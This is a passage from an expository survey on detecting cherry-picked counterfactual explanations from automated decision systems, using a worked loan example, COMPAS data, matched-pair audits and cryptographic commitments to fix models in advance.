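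Explanations can be discriminatory even when the model is not. Suppose the lender wants some refused applicants to reapply and others to stay away. It could tell the first group about small changes they can make soon, and the second that they need several more years in the job. Each letter could be true and pass the claim test, because the unequal treatment lies entirely in who gets which letter. Goethals and colleagues give the example of a hiring company that offers worse explanations to applicants who are older or have health conditions.

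A subtler motive for choosing among true explanations is profit. A company could tell a job applicant that knowing the programming language Python would have got them an interview, next to an advertisement for a Python course. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that explains how to qualify for a loan at the interest rate most profitable to itself. The borrower may not realise that a different change would have qualified them for a cheaper loan. Neither case requires a false statement or a protected attribute.

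Some providers may have good intentions. Goethals and colleagues mention one that avoids explanations that would reinforce a stereotype, but they doubt that a private company should make that decision without oversight.

### A definition of cherry-picking

To say that a provider chose improperly, one needs to know what it should have chosen. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, supply a definition. It starts from the set of admissible explanations for a person x:

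S(x) = {A(f, x) : f ∈ F, A ∈ M}

F is the set of models the provider considers, and M is the set of search methods. A(f, x) is the counterfactual that method A returns for model f and person x. Many methods make random choices, and a number called a seed determines them. Hinns and colleagues treat the same method with a different seed as a different member of M, so each member always returns the same counterfactual for a given model and person.

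A utility function u(x, e) then gives every admissible explanation e a score. If the provider prefers explanations that change few inputs, the score is minus the number of inputs changed. Sorting by score produces a ranking, with a fixed rule for ties so that exactly one explanation comes first. An explanation is cherry-picked if

rank(e) > 1

By this definition, a provider cherry-picks when it has a better explanation by its own standard and reports another. Suppose the lender's rule is to change as few inputs as possible and to break ties by the order of the form, on which sex comes first. The rule selects "if you had been a man" for Ana, so sending her the letter about income is cherry-picking. If income comes first on the form, the rule selects the explanation about income, and the lender has done nothing wrong by this definition, although Ana learns just as little from the same letter.

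The definition assumes that the rule is sound and that nobody chose it with the results in mind. It therefore does not count a lender as cherry-picking if the lender scales by range from the start, knowing that this will keep sex out of its letters. Hinns and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether a rule is fair, but they regard frequent ties as a warning, because a rule that often fails to decide between explanations leaves the choice to an arbitrary tie-break.

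### A rule announced after the results

An auditor sees only the rule that the provider states, which may not be the one it used. The provider can decide what to state after looking at the explanations. Hinns and colleagues call withholding the real procedure "omittance".

In their example, a woman of 30 who earns €25,000 in a temporary job is refused. The model yields five valid counterfactuals. The one with the fewest changes alters two inputs, raising her income to €28,000 and changing her sex to male. The provider would rather not mention sex, so it prefers one that alters three inputs, in which she earns €26,000, has a permanent job and is 31.

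So the provider announces that it ranks explanations by straight-line distance after scaling each input by its range. Its preferred explanation now comes first at a distance of 1.025, less than 2 percent ahead of the explanation naming sex, at 1.044. An auditor who repeats the calculation will get the same result. The provider can also defend the rule, because counting changed inputs left three of the five explanations tied and distance separates them all.

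### Detection when the provider discloses everything

Hinns and colleagues tested detection on the Adult data set, which contains personal records often used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. A random forest made the decisions, and a program called DiCE generated the explanations. They set DiCE to replace one input with a value from other people's records, then replace more inputs until the decision changed. Running it with ten random seeds gave ten candidate explanations per person. Their imagined provider avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status, and hid this behind a more respectable rule.

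In the setting most favourable to the auditor, the provider hands over its stated models, methods, ranking, code and seeds. When the provider claimed to report the nearest candidate by distance, the auditor reran the procedure on the first ten people and exposed the selection by finding that some of the reported explanations were not the nearest.

When the provider claimed instead to report the candidate with the fewest changed inputs, checking the first ten people revealed no discrepancy. Among the first 100, eight had a candidate with fewer changes than the one reported. Candidates rarely tie on distance but often tie on the number of changed inputs, and each tie gives the provider a way to avoid reporting a change to sex without breaking its stated rule.

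A larger sample makes the auditor more likely to find a discrepancy. If 8 percent of cases contain one, a random sample of ten will include none of them with probability 0.92¹⁰, or about 43 percent. With thirty-six cases, that probability falls to 5 percent. The auditor in this example also compared only the explanations' scores. If the provider had committed to a tie-breaking rule, the auditor could have checked which of the tied explanations the provider should have sent, and might have found a mismatch among the first ten cases.

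However, no sample is large enough if the provider picks its rule after seeing all the cases the auditor will examine. Hinns and colleagues conclude that rerunning the code can show that an explanation follows the stated procedure, but not that the provider disclosed everything it tried. An auditor with access to the model can at least use the omission test to find out whether sex affects the model's decisions, whatever the provider's reasons for not mentioning it.

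### Detection without the seeds or the model

Auditors often lack full access. The provider may share its code but not its random seeds, or may keep the model private. The auditor then cannot reconstruct the set of admissible explanations, because another run of the search might always return a new one.

An auditor can't reliably spot selective explanations by checking whether they change more inputs than honest ones. Hinns and colleagues tested this on 500 people. They trained the model with 50 different seeds and, separately, ran the search with 50 different seeds. They ran each of these 100 setups twice, once with every input free to change and once with the sensitive inputs locked. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the search with locked inputs changed fewer inputs on average.

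This can happen because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, and locking some inputs can keep it from changing them unnecessarily. An exhaustive search for the fewest changes could not give this result, since an unrestricted search can find everything a restricted one can. The finding therefore applies to searches that stop at a good enough answer, as most counterfactual methods do.

The same problem affected two other measures of quality, the new case's distance from the original and its realism. Changing the seed often moved the averages more than locking the sensitive inputs did, and switching to another of DiCE's search methods moved them even more. The selective explanations often fell near the middle of the range for honest runs, so an auditor who flagged unusual averages would mostly flag honest runs with unlucky seeds. These experiments used one data set and one family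 of programs, so the exact proportions may not hold for others.

### Detection from the explanations alone

In the hardest setting, the auditor has only the letters, as when recipients pool them or send them to a journalist. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable here if nothing restricts the models, the methods or the ranking.

One can imagine a model and a method that would produce any given explanation, so if all models and methods are allowed, every conceivable explanation is admissible. To clear the provider, the auditor would have to show that none of these explanations ranks higher than the one in the letter. If the ranking is also unrestricted, there is no general way to show this.

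Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the set of possible explanations is finite in practice, though usually enormous. If the ranking of explanations is known, an auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding one explanation better than the one the provider gave. Ruling out cherry-picking is harder because it may require checking the entire set.

A second proposition shows what changes when the provider says it uses a simple kind of model. It relies on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is. The dimension is the largest n for which some set of n cases can be split into approvals and refusals in every possible way, with each split produced by some model in the family. For linear formulas with two numerical inputs, it is three. If the letters imply a pattern of decisions that no model in the stated family could produce, something in the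 provider's account is false.

Consider a model with only income and sex as inputs. It approves people of one sex only if they earn more than €50,000 and people of the other only if they earn €50,000 or less. Some refused applicants therefore receive letters advising them to earn more, and others receive letters advising them to earn less. A linear formula cannot produce both kinds of advice, because it gives income the same weight for everyone. If the provider says that its formula is linear, the letters contradict that claim, and an auditor can see this without querying the model.

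This test lets the auditor detect only false statements about the model or the method. Ana's lender does use a linear formula, so it could send letters about income for years without producing an impossible pattern. The test also has little power when the provider admits to using a large neural network, which can fit almost anything. Hinns and colleagues note that retail banks have long used linear scorecards because they are robust and easy to interpret and govern, but no law requires banks to keep their models that simple.

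### Fixing the rule in advance

Because detection works so poorly, Hinns and colleagues want to restrict the choice of explanation beforehand. They ask providers to disclose the complete procedure, including every setting, seed and computing limit. The limit should be set in evaluations rather than minutes, since the amount of searching a computer does in a minute depends on its hardware. They ask software developers to let users control all the seeds, and auditors to rerun the declared procedure and also vary the seeds and settings. They think regulators should agree on standards for each field, so that all banks, for example, would use the same ranking and the same kinds of model.

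Barocas and colleagues had made a weaker demand, that providers should at an absolute minimum disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest considering a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, as a lawyer must for a client. Such a duty would cover a lender that steers applicants towards expensive loans, which disclosing the method might not prevent.

Fixing a rule in advance stops a provider from choosing it after seeing the explanations, provided someone can prove when it was fixed, for example with the cryptographic commitments discussed later. But the provider can still predict which explanations a rule will favor and choose the rule accordingly. The lender can work out without a trial run that scaling by range will put sex last.

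If a regulator set the rule, the lender would lose that choice, but the regulator would have to decide how many euros one year of employment is worth, and for whom. Goethals and colleagues expect that no method will be best everywhere, and want the people affected by the decisions to have a say. If the regulator chose scaling by range because it is simple, every lender could leave sex out of its explanations with official approval.

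### Publishing the seeds

An auditor can use a published seed to reproduce a letter exactly, but can't tell from it how many other seeds the provider tried. Suppose the lender breaks three-way ties like Ana's at random. Two seeds in three will produce a letter that doesn't mention sex, so a seed published for that letter alone is almost no evidence that the lender didn't pick it for that result.

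Choosing a convenient explanation is harder if the provider must use the same seed for every applicant. With ten applicants in Ana's position, about one seed in 58 keeps sex out of all ten letters, and a computer could still find one quickly. With a hundred, the share falls to (2/3)¹⁰⁰, and no computer could realistically find one. A simpler safeguard is to stop the provider from choosing the seed. Hinns and colleagues suggest declaring seeds beforehand or combining results over many seeds. Neither measure helps when the counterfactual search makes no random choices, because the provider can still choose its settings.

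### Requiring several explanations

The lender could send Ana several explanations, since a single letter can hide so much. This would give her more options, but someone would still have to decide which explanations count as diverse. Three different explanations could cite income alone, years alone, and a mixture of the two, without any of them mentioning sex.

Requiring every tied explanation would close that gap. Ignatiev and colleagues show how to join all the nearest counterfactuals into one statement with "or". When distance means the number of inputs changed, Ana's would read: "€6,000 more income, or three more years in your job, or being a man." That is short and tells her what she needs to know, but a typical decision in their experiments had 19 alternatives, and for 428 decisions the computer had not finished listing them after five minutes. If distance means the scaled total, there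 is no tie and the statement includes only income.

Ana's three alternatives also show why companies resist this remedy. Anyone who knows that the formula is linear can use them to work out how much each input counts, and can then use her file to recover the lender's whole formula. Barocas and colleagues warn that diverse explanations may reveal enough to reconstruct a model, and they expect firms worried about trade secrets or about applicants gaming the system to refuse to provide them.

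Brughmans and colleagues share this concern and add that a full list may overwhelm the recipient. Summarising many counterfactuals in one might help, but different summarising methods could also disagree. They favour having the provider document its choices so that a third party can judge whether it properly considered the recipient's interests.

### Requiring a report on protected attributes

A narrower duty would avoid the question of which explanation is best. The lender could send whatever advice it liked, as long as each refusal also stated whether a change of sex alone would have altered the decision. Ana's letter would have to state that it would have, whatever ranking, scale or tie-break the lender used.

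Bea's letter would truthfully say no, since the lender would also have refused a man with her file. The duty would cover her only if it required the lender to report both the income she needed as a woman (€34,000) and the income a man would have needed (€28,000). An auditor would have to check both figures, but that takes only a few queries because the duty specifies exactly what the lender must report.

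The duty covers only the attributes on its list, so it would not stop a lender from choosing its advice for profit or giving some customers easier advice than others. It also does not cover proxies, which are permitted inputs that carry information about a protected attribute. If the lender deleted the box for sex and gave six points for never having worked part-time, it could truthfully state in its letters that sex made no difference, even if far more men than women received the points.

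## What one explanation can show and what many can

The claim test and the omission test both require running the lender's system, which Ana can't do. She has one decision, one reason and her own file. She can use these to check whether the reason describes her accurately and whether it fits the decision. If the letter mentioned seven years in her job, she would know it was wrong. A letter citing her €28,000 income passes both checks, whether or not the lender is hiding something.

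Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a recipient in this position to someone turned away by a nightclub bouncer. The bouncer rejects people because of their skin colour. This is illegal, so he might blame their white shoes instead. The person is wearing white shoes and hasn't got in, so everything they can observe is consistent with that reason. The bouncer problem is to find out, from decisions and explanations alone, whether a rule uses a factor that the provider does not want to mention.

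Facebook let users ask why they were seeing a particular advertisement. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a study in which Andreou and colleagues found the answers incomplete and sometimes misleading. Users could compare an answer with their own profile but could not see how Facebook chose advertisements for anyone else.

### Why any single refusal fits a lawful rule

A rule is lawful here if changing a protected attribute never changes its decision. The lender's form allows 101 incomes and 41 lengths of service, which makes 4,141 combinations. A lawful rule makes the same decision for men and women with the same combination. Lawful rules come in pairs that make opposite decisions on every combination, and exactly one rule in each pair refuses Ana. Half of all lawful rules therefore refuse her, so the refusal alone cannot show that the lender used an unlawful rule.

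The reason in her letter doesn't show whether the decision depended on sex either, because that reason is equally true of the second formula described earlier, which leaves out sex.

This is compatible with the finding of Yadav and colleagues that one counterfactual can reveal whether a linear model uses sex, because their result requires a truthful provider that has agreed in advance how to choose the counterfactual. Ana has no such agreement with her lender. A letter that named sex could incriminate the lender, but a letter that left it out could not show that the lender had ignored sex.

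Adding more people narrows down the possible rules slowly. Each new applicant with a different income or length of service halves the number of lawful rules that fit, but after a hundred applicants, each with a different combination, 2⁴⁰⁴¹ lawful rules remain. Most of them are absurd. For example, a rule might approve people earning €27,000, refuse them at €28,000 and approve them again at €29,000.

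Ruling out absurd rules lets an auditor learn more from a pool of cases. Suppose everyone accepts that more income or a longer time in the job never counts against an applicant. If the lender refuses a woman with €30,000 and four years in her job but approves a man with €28,000 and three years, no lawful rule that meets this assumption can produce both decisions. Without the assumption, a lawful rule could produce both, and the auditor would have to find two people with the same permitted inputs but different decisions.

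### Ana and Ben

Ben earns €28,000 and has been in his job for three years, like Ana. He scores 40 and the lender approves him. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such cases an incoherent pair, which means that they are alike in every permitted input but received different decisions. In their notation, an input x consists of a permitted part xₗ and a part x_d that the provider may not use or does not want to mention. Two inputs x¹ and x² form an incoherent pair under the model C if

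xₗ¹ = xₗ² and C(x¹) ≠ C(x²)

If the decision depended only on the permitted inputs, the same permitted inputs would always lead to the same decision. Ana and Ben have the same permitted inputs but received different decisions, so the decision depended on a hidden factor.

Conversely, if a model ever uses a hidden factor, there are two possible inputs that differ only in that factor and get different decisions. An auditor who tested every possible input would find them. That is feasible for the lender's 8,282 possible files, but not for most modern systems.

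Ben's loan does not refute Ana's letter, because "€6,000 more would have got you the loan" describes how the lender would have treated a woman who earned €34,000, and Ben is a man. His loan does refute the suggestion that sex played no part in the decision. Ana may have taken that from the letter, but the lender never wrote it.

The bouncer's explanation is different because it implies a general rule. Le Merrer and Trédan assume that an explanation works like "if a, then b", so the reason given would lead to the same decision for anyone it describes. One guest who gets in with white shoes would then refute the bouncer, and Ben would refute a letter stating that the lender refuses everyone with €28,000 and three years in the job. A counterfactual makes no claim about everyone, so it is harder to refute with somebody else's case.

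Another customer's case could still prove Ana's letter false, for example if a woman with €34,000 and three years in her job was also refused. Other people's files can therefore stand in for both of the auditor's tests. That woman's case would serve as the claim test and Ben's as the omission test. Both are decisions about real customers, so the lender had no chance to answer differently for an auditor.

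### What else could explain the difference

An incoherent pair proves that something outside the permitted inputs mattered, but not that it was sex. The lender might have changed its formula between the two applications, or an employee might have overruled the software for Ben. Ana and Ben must also match on every permitted input, including any they don't know about. If the lender also considers existing debts, and Ben has fewer, they are not an incoherent pair.

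This lets the lender answer Ben's case by naming another permitted input on which he and Ana differ. Such an answer is easy to make up afterwards, so the list of inputs needs to exist before anyone compares cases. The answer also commits the lender to a new claim. If the lender says debts made the difference, for example, then a woman with Ana's income and years but Ben's debts should have got the loan.

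More pairs help identify the factor. Suppose an auditor finds ten incoherent pairs, each with one man and one woman, and the man got the loan in all ten. If chance had decided who got the loan in each pair, men would get all ten only about once in a thousand trials. An employee's whim could explain Ben's loan but is unlikely to explain all ten unless the employee was favouring men.

Associations that fight discrimination used the same reasoning long before anyone applied it to software. Le Merrer and Trédan describe how these associations send several people to a club who differ only in the feature under suspicion, such as skin colour, and compare how the bouncer treats them. Human testers never match as exactly as two files in a database can, and the bouncer may notice the test.

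### How rare incoherent pairs are

An incoherent pair can be hard to find even when the discrimination is crude. The lender gives every man six extra points, but this changes the decision for only 114 of the 4,141 combinations of income and years, or 2.75 percent. An auditor who starts with Ana's file and changes her sex finds a pair on the first query, while one who picks combinations at random must try 165 of them to have a 99 percent chance of finding a pair.

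Le Merrer and Trédan measured this rarity by training 30 small neural networks on real data from the German Credit data set, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 inputs and labels each customer a good or bad risk. Following earlier researchers, they treated four inputs as discriminatory: age, employment, whether the customer was a foreigner, and an entry for sex and status. They set 50 customers aside, chose one of these inputs, and replaced each customer's value with those of the other 49 in turn, recording how often the network's decision changed. Each round produced 2,450 altered files.

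Swapping a single input changed between 0.27 and 2.27 percent of decisions on average. Swapping all four at once changed 4.25 percent. If a share p of all pairs is incoherent, the number of random pairs that leaves a 1 percent chance of missing them all is

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

This is the exact version of the earlier approximation for random testing. At 4.25 percent it gives just over 106 pairs, which rounds up to 107.

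| Input swapped | Decisions changed | Pairs for 99% confidence | Pairs for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

The preprint gives 160 pairs for all four inputs at 99 percent confidence, and the journal version, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), repeats this number. It probably comes from a slip in the confidence level. Using ln(0.001), which corresponds to 99.9 percent, instead of ln(0.01) reproduces all five published numbers, although those for age and employment are swapped. With the correction, detection takes about a third fewer pairs than reported.

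The percentages describe small networks from 2019, not lenders in general. Nobody designed these networks to discriminate or to hide anything, so the experiment measures how much ordinary models happened to depend on the four inputs. For sex and status, the standard deviation was 0.51 percentage points, almost twice the average, so some networks must have been far more sensitive than others. The table therefore understates how many pairs are needed for a network with below-average sensitivity.

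Swapping also makes incoherent pairs look rarer than a targeted search would. Two customers often have the same entry for sex and status, so swapping these entries changes nothing but still counts as a test. An auditor who always changes the input avoids those wasted queries. In a separate trial, Le Merrer and Trédan put random values into one of the four inputs, such as any age from 18 to 100, and 8.09 percent of decisions changed. They warn that a provider might recognise such artificial customers. They also leave open whether a better-designed search would find pairs faster. One option is to search near the threshold, as the auditor did with Bea's file.

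### What a failed search proves

Suppose an auditor tests 107 random pairs and finds none incoherent. It is then unlikely that 4.25 percent or more of all pairs are incoherent, because such a model would pass the test less than 1 percent of the time. A share of 1 percent is still possible, because a model with that share would pass about a third of the time. Yadav and colleagues accept the same limit, and guarantee nothing about models whose share of incoherent pairs is above zero but no larger than the threshold the auditor chose.

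One incoherent pair can show that the lender fabricated an explanation, but no practical number of matching decisions can completely rule that out. This matters most to an honest provider. Le Merrer and Trédan suspect that most users want proof that there was no fabrication, and they note that looking for incoherent pairs is an inefficient way to get it.

How many pairs an auditor needs depends on how strongly the rule discriminates. Take matched pairs of one man and one woman, and suppose that the lender approves the man in a share P of them. Let α be the woman's chance of approval divided by the man's. If the lender never approves the woman while refusing the man, the share of incoherent pairs is

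P(1 − α)

If the system approves 60 percent of the men and 48 percent of the women, the ratio α is 0.8 and 12 percent of pairs are incoherent, so an auditor would need 37 pairs. The value 0.8 comes from a rule of thumb that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has advocated, under which a lower ratio suggests discrimination.

The general version of this formula also covers rules that favour men in some files and women in others. A lender could approve half the men and half the women, so that α is 1 and the approval rates look fair, and still give the man and the woman different decisions in half of all matched pairs. Checking a handful of matched pairs would reveal these differences, which comparing approval rates would miss.

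### Reasons that pass a check against past records

Some explanations can be publicly checked and still have almost nothing to do with the model. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, tested how many decisions an organisation could defend with such explanations. They used records published by the news organisation ProPublica from Broward County, Florida, where courts had used COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The records included whether each person was arrested again within two years.

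The imagined provider gives reasons that compare a defendant with similar people in the past. For example, it might say that people charged with a felony who had two earlier juvenile convictions were significantly less likely to reoffend than defendants in general. In the main version of the experiment, each reason could cite at most two facts. Reasons could use the charge and the person's criminal record, but not race, sex or age. A recipient could confirm the comparison in the public records.

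Zhou and Joachims built the reasons from 4,937 past cases and tried them on another 1,235. For 846 of these, or 68 percent, the provider could have defended either decision, because it had one reason that passed the check for calling the person high-risk and another that passed for calling the same person low-risk. For the rest, it had a passing reason for only one decision.

They then paired these reasons with four decision systems. One used the COMPAS ratings, one ranked people purely by race, one always predicted correctly, and one decided at random. The provider could defend 91 percent of the COMPAS decisions, 88 percent of the racist system's and 83 percent of the random system's. A defendant could therefore learn almost nothing from a passing reason about whether the court had used a good system, a racist one or a random one.

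Part of the provider's success comes from the multiple comparisons problem. Suppose an irrelevant comparison passes a significance test one time in twenty. If the provider tries fourteen independent ones, the chance that at least one will pass is better than even, and with a hundred it is over 99 percent. The recipient sees only the comparison that passed and doesn't know how many others the provider tried. The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Zhou and Joachims left that correction out because a recipient could not know how large it should be.

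A correction would remove flukes, but the provider could still choose between real differences. A defendant with many past convictions and a minor current charge may belong to one group that reoffends more than average and another that reoffends less. More data would not remove either difference, so the provider could cite whichever suited its decision, just as the lender can choose between income and years.

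Nobody in this experiment checked the reasons against the model that made the decision, which limits what it shows about counterfactuals. A counterfactual has to be true of the model. If a racist system ignored criminal records, the statement "with one fewer conviction we would have rated you low-risk" would fail the claim test. A comparison with past defendants could pass its own check even though the system never used convictions. Zhou and Joachims have shown that a reason is worth little when the recipient can check it only against facts about the world, so recipients have grounds to ask for counterfactuals instead.

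### When recipients compare their reasons

Zhou and Joachims next supposed that all the defendants shared their files, decisions and reasons. An auditor could then look for contradictions, using measures from *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022). One of these, consistency, measures whether people who received the same reason also received the same decision. A provider can score perfectly on it by never giving the same reason for opposite decisions.

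Sufficiency is more demanding because it also counts people whom the reason describes but who received a different one. Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate it with software that identifies landscapes. If it labels one photograph a savannah because it contains a zebra, it should label every photograph with a zebra a savannah, whatever reason accompanies the others. For a case x with the decision f(x), let F be the set of cases that its reason describes. The sufficiency of the whole system is the average over all cases x of

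Pr(f(x′) = f(x)), with x′ drawn from F

Suppose the lender refuses Ana because she earns less than €30,000 and has been in her job for less than five years. This describes four people in the pool: Ana, Ben, Bea and Carl. Carl is a man who earns €20,000 a year, as Bea does, and has been in his job for three years. He scores 32, so the lender refuses him too. Three of the four are refused, so the sufficiency of Ana's reason is 0.75. Adding "and is a woman" to the reason leaves only Ana and Bea, both refused, and raises its sufficiency to 1.

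With reasons of up to three facts, sufficiency was 0.671 for the COMPAS ratings and 0.617 for the racist system. An auditor who saw only the racist system's score would have had trouble interpreting it. Reasons short enough to read can't capture everything a decision depends on, so even the system that always predicted correctly reached only 0.668. Zhou and Joachims found no natural threshold separating dishonest reasons from merely simple ones.

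### Rival explanations

Auditors can write their own reasons, using factors that the provider avoided, and see whether these fit the decisions better than the provider's reasons do. Zhou and Joachims tried this by generating the reasons again with race added to the facts a reason could cite. The table shows the sufficiency of both sets.

| Decision system | Reasons without race | Reasons that may cite race |
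|---|---|---|
| COMPAS ratings | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| Ranking by race | 0.617 | 0.923 |
| Always correct | 0.668 | 0.681 |
| Random | 0.498 | 0.503 |

Sufficiency rose by 0.31 for the racist system and by less than 0.02 for the COMPAS ratings. This was the clearest sign of a malicious system in the experiments. To detect it, the auditor needed only the cases, including each person's race, and the decisions, without any queries or explanations from the provider.

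The jump was large partly because the racist system considered only race. A system that gave race a small weight would produce a smaller jump, perhaps no larger than the one for the COMPAS ratings. The extra fact produced some rise for all four systems, even the random one, so a small rise is weak evidence. The reasons also became more specific, and an auditor can nearly always improve the fit by making reasons narrower. For the COMPAS ratings, the share of people whose reason applied to nobody else's decision rose from 4 to almost 8 percent.

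A better fit does not prove that the model uses the added factor either. If men in a bank's records earn more than women, explanations that mention sex may predict the model's decisions well even though it looks only at income. Matching people on the permitted inputs avoids this problem, so an incoherent pair is stronger evidence than a rise in sufficiency. Rival explanations are more useful for choosing which factor to investigate next, especially when the auditor can't find exact matches.

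### Who has both refusals and approvals

Both methods require somebody to collect cases. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many harms from AI systems become visible only in a collection of reports, and that reporting systems that handle each report separately seem to have had little effect beyond the individual case. The paper contrasts these with VAERS, the American database of adverse events after vaccination, where the concern is the reports taken together. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) applies similar reasoning to discrimination, pooling reports to look for groups that are harmed disproportionately often.

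A collection of complaints may include Ana, who was refused a loan, but Ben got his and has no reason to complain. A pool that contains only refusals cannot contain an incoherent pair, because such a pair needs one approval. If the organisers recruit approved customers separately, they may attract more men or more women by accident, which would distort a comparison of approval rates or a sufficiency score. An incoherent pair would still be proof, however the two people came to be in the pool.

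Counterfactual letters can partly make up for the missing approvals, because they describe decisions that nobody has received. Suppose Bea's letter says she needed at least €14,000 more income, and Carl's says €8,000 more would have been enough. Carl's letter implies that the lender would approve a man who earns €28,000 and has three years in his job. Bea's implies that it would refuse a woman with the same income and time in the job. If both letters are true, they reveal an incoherent pair even though the lender refused both people.

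The words "at least" are essential. If Bea's letter stated only that €14,000 more would have been enough, both letters could be true of a lawful rule that required €28,000 from everybody with three years in the job. The €14,000 would just be more than she needed. A lender that never states the smallest sufficient change therefore makes it much harder for customers to learn from each other's letters. Even then, pooled letters can sometimes contradict what a provider claims about its type of model, as in the earlier example of letters that give opposite advice about income.

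Bea and Carl have the same income, but they don't need to. Each letter replaces the income on the form, so the two people only need to match on everything else. Ana has also been in her job for three years, so her letter would serve as well as Bea's if it stated that she needed at least €6,000 more.

### How large the pool must be

With two permitted inputs, matches are easy to find. Suppose the lender's applicants are spread evenly over the 8,282 possible files. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that customers who don't coordinate cover all possible inputs very slowly. Covering every input on this form would take about 75,000 applicants. But one incoherent pair is enough, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of applicants. About 670 random applicants, including those approved, give an even chance of finding such a pair, and about 1,840 give a 99 percent chance.

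Finding a match becomes impractical as the form grows. If the form had twenty independent yes-or-no questions, and half the applicants answered yes to each, only about one applicant in a million would match Ana on all of them. Le Merrer and Trédan report that researchers have counted up to 893 inputs for a single user of Facebook's advertising system, and users may not know what those inputs are.

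Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, prove a related result about explanations of how a model behaves near a particular case. Each explanation consists of a region around the recipient and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions there. A group of customers can check an explanation by comparing its rule with the decisions that others in that region received. The fewer people a region contains, the more cases the group needs, and when the model uses many inputs, the regions are often too small to contain anyone else.

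Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that collectives of users can never audit explanations in typical high-dimensional settings, even with a non-governmental organisation to coordinate them. An auditor would need more access to the model. Their proof covers methods such as LIME and Anchors, but a counterfactual does not fit their definition because it names another case instead of giving a rule for a region. Customers who pool their explanations still face the same difficulty when they have to find someone whose file matches the one a counterfactual describes. The conclusion is too strong for a short scorecard like the lender's, since the same paper proves that checking becomes possible when the regions contain enough people.

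Members also lose more privacy as the pool grows. German Credit customers would have to reveal their savings and employment to each other, and matching works best with the exact details that make a person easy to identify. Rounding incomes to the nearest €10,000 would protect people better, but it would put Ana in the same group as a woman with €34,000, whom the lender approves for a lawful reason. Members would also have to disclose their sex or race, which many people will not want to share with strangers.

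Researchers can get around this by acting as customers themselves. Le Merrer and Trédan mention a study of Uber's surge pricing in which Chen and colleagues ran 43 accounts and pooled the data from them. That works for a service that quotes prices to anyone who opens an app. Submitting 43 loan applications in invented names would be fraud, so a consumer group studying Ana's lender would need volunteers or the lender's permission.

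A credit broker is in a better position, since it already sends applications from many men and women to the same lenders and learns the results. It may hesitate to publish them because those lenders pay its commission. A regulator or court with the power to demand the lender's files could search every decision, including approvals, and would not have to publish anyone's details. It could find Ben without waiting for him to come forward, if the lender handed over his file.

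## Checking that the tested model is the one that decided

A regulator who obtains the lender's model and files still has to establish that the lender used them when it refused Ana. The claim and omission tests raise the same problem, because querying a system shows only how that system behaves. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) notes that however much an organisation discloses about a rule, people affected by a decision can still wonder whether it used that rule in their own case.

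Kroll and colleagues want decisions to have procedural regularity, which means that the provider applies the same rule to everyone, fixes it before knowing whom it will affect, and can reproduce each decision from the rule and the inputs. If the rule needs random numbers, nobody with an interest in the result controls them. The lender's formula could meet all these conditions, since it gives every man the same six points, and Kroll and colleagues accept that a regular procedure may still be bad policy. But without regularity, an auditor could study the rule and learn nothing about the decisions.

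### The records behind one decision

To check Ana's refusal, an auditor needs the version of the model that decided it, the inputs the lender recorded, the decision and the explanation in her letter, and all four must match. Suppose the lender shows the auditor its second formula, which has no term for sex. That formula would have refused Ben, whom the lender approved. But if somebody also changes the income in his stored file from €28,000 to €34,000, the formula approves him too. Only a person with a copy of Ben's original application could notice the change.

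The record of the explanation should include the search method and ranking that produced it. Otherwise the provider can still choose a selection rule afterwards that fits the letter.

### Logs and replay

The easiest safeguard is to keep a log of these records that an auditor can replay. The auditor loads the stored model, submits Ana's stored file and checks that the model refuses it. The auditor then reruns the search and checks that it returns the €6,000 in her letter.

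For a model as small as the lender's, storage costs almost nothing. Systems that keep learning cost more to log because they may change their rule after every decision, so a copy made on Friday may not reproduce Monday's results. Kroll and colleagues add that a program's behaviour can depend on its surroundings, such as a database that changes between runs. Storing all of that for later replay is possible but unwieldy.

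The lender writes the log and can rewrite it, so a successful replay proves only that the stored records agree with each other, not that they are genuine. The best protection is for recipients to keep their own copies. If every letter listed the inputs the lender had used, Ben would have proof of his €28,000.

### A commitment made before the decisions

A cryptographic commitment stops the lender from replacing the model later. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed envelope that anyone can hold but nobody can read or alter. A simple version is

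c = H(r, M)

The lender applies a hash function, H, to the file containing its model, M, together with a long random number, r. H is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string. The lender publishes the result, c, and keeps M and r secret. Later it gives both to an auditor, who repeats the calculation and compares the result with c. If the lender hashed M alone, a competitor could write down likely models, hash each one and see which matched c.

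If the lender removes the six points for men after refusing Ana and gives the auditor the new formula, the result will not match c. The published string is a few hundred bytes at most, whatever the size of the model. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes combining commitments with more demanding cryptography for court-approved surveillance in the United States, and reports that the combination runs efficiently at the scale of the federal judiciary.

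A commitment does not prove that the lender ever used M. The lender could commit to the second formula in January and decide with the first all year. But it would then have to defend a formula it chose before knowing which customers would come forward. The committed formula yields a refusal for Ben's application, so if he produces that application and his approval, the lender cannot switch to another formula that fits both.

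The lender could also publish several commitments and later open the most convenient one. A public register with one version in force at a time would prevent this if nobody could back-date an entry. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* describes a record-keeping system with this property, built partly on blockchain tools. The same register could hold hashes of the customers' files, so that any later change to Ben's recorded income could be detected.

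### Inspection by a regulator or court expert

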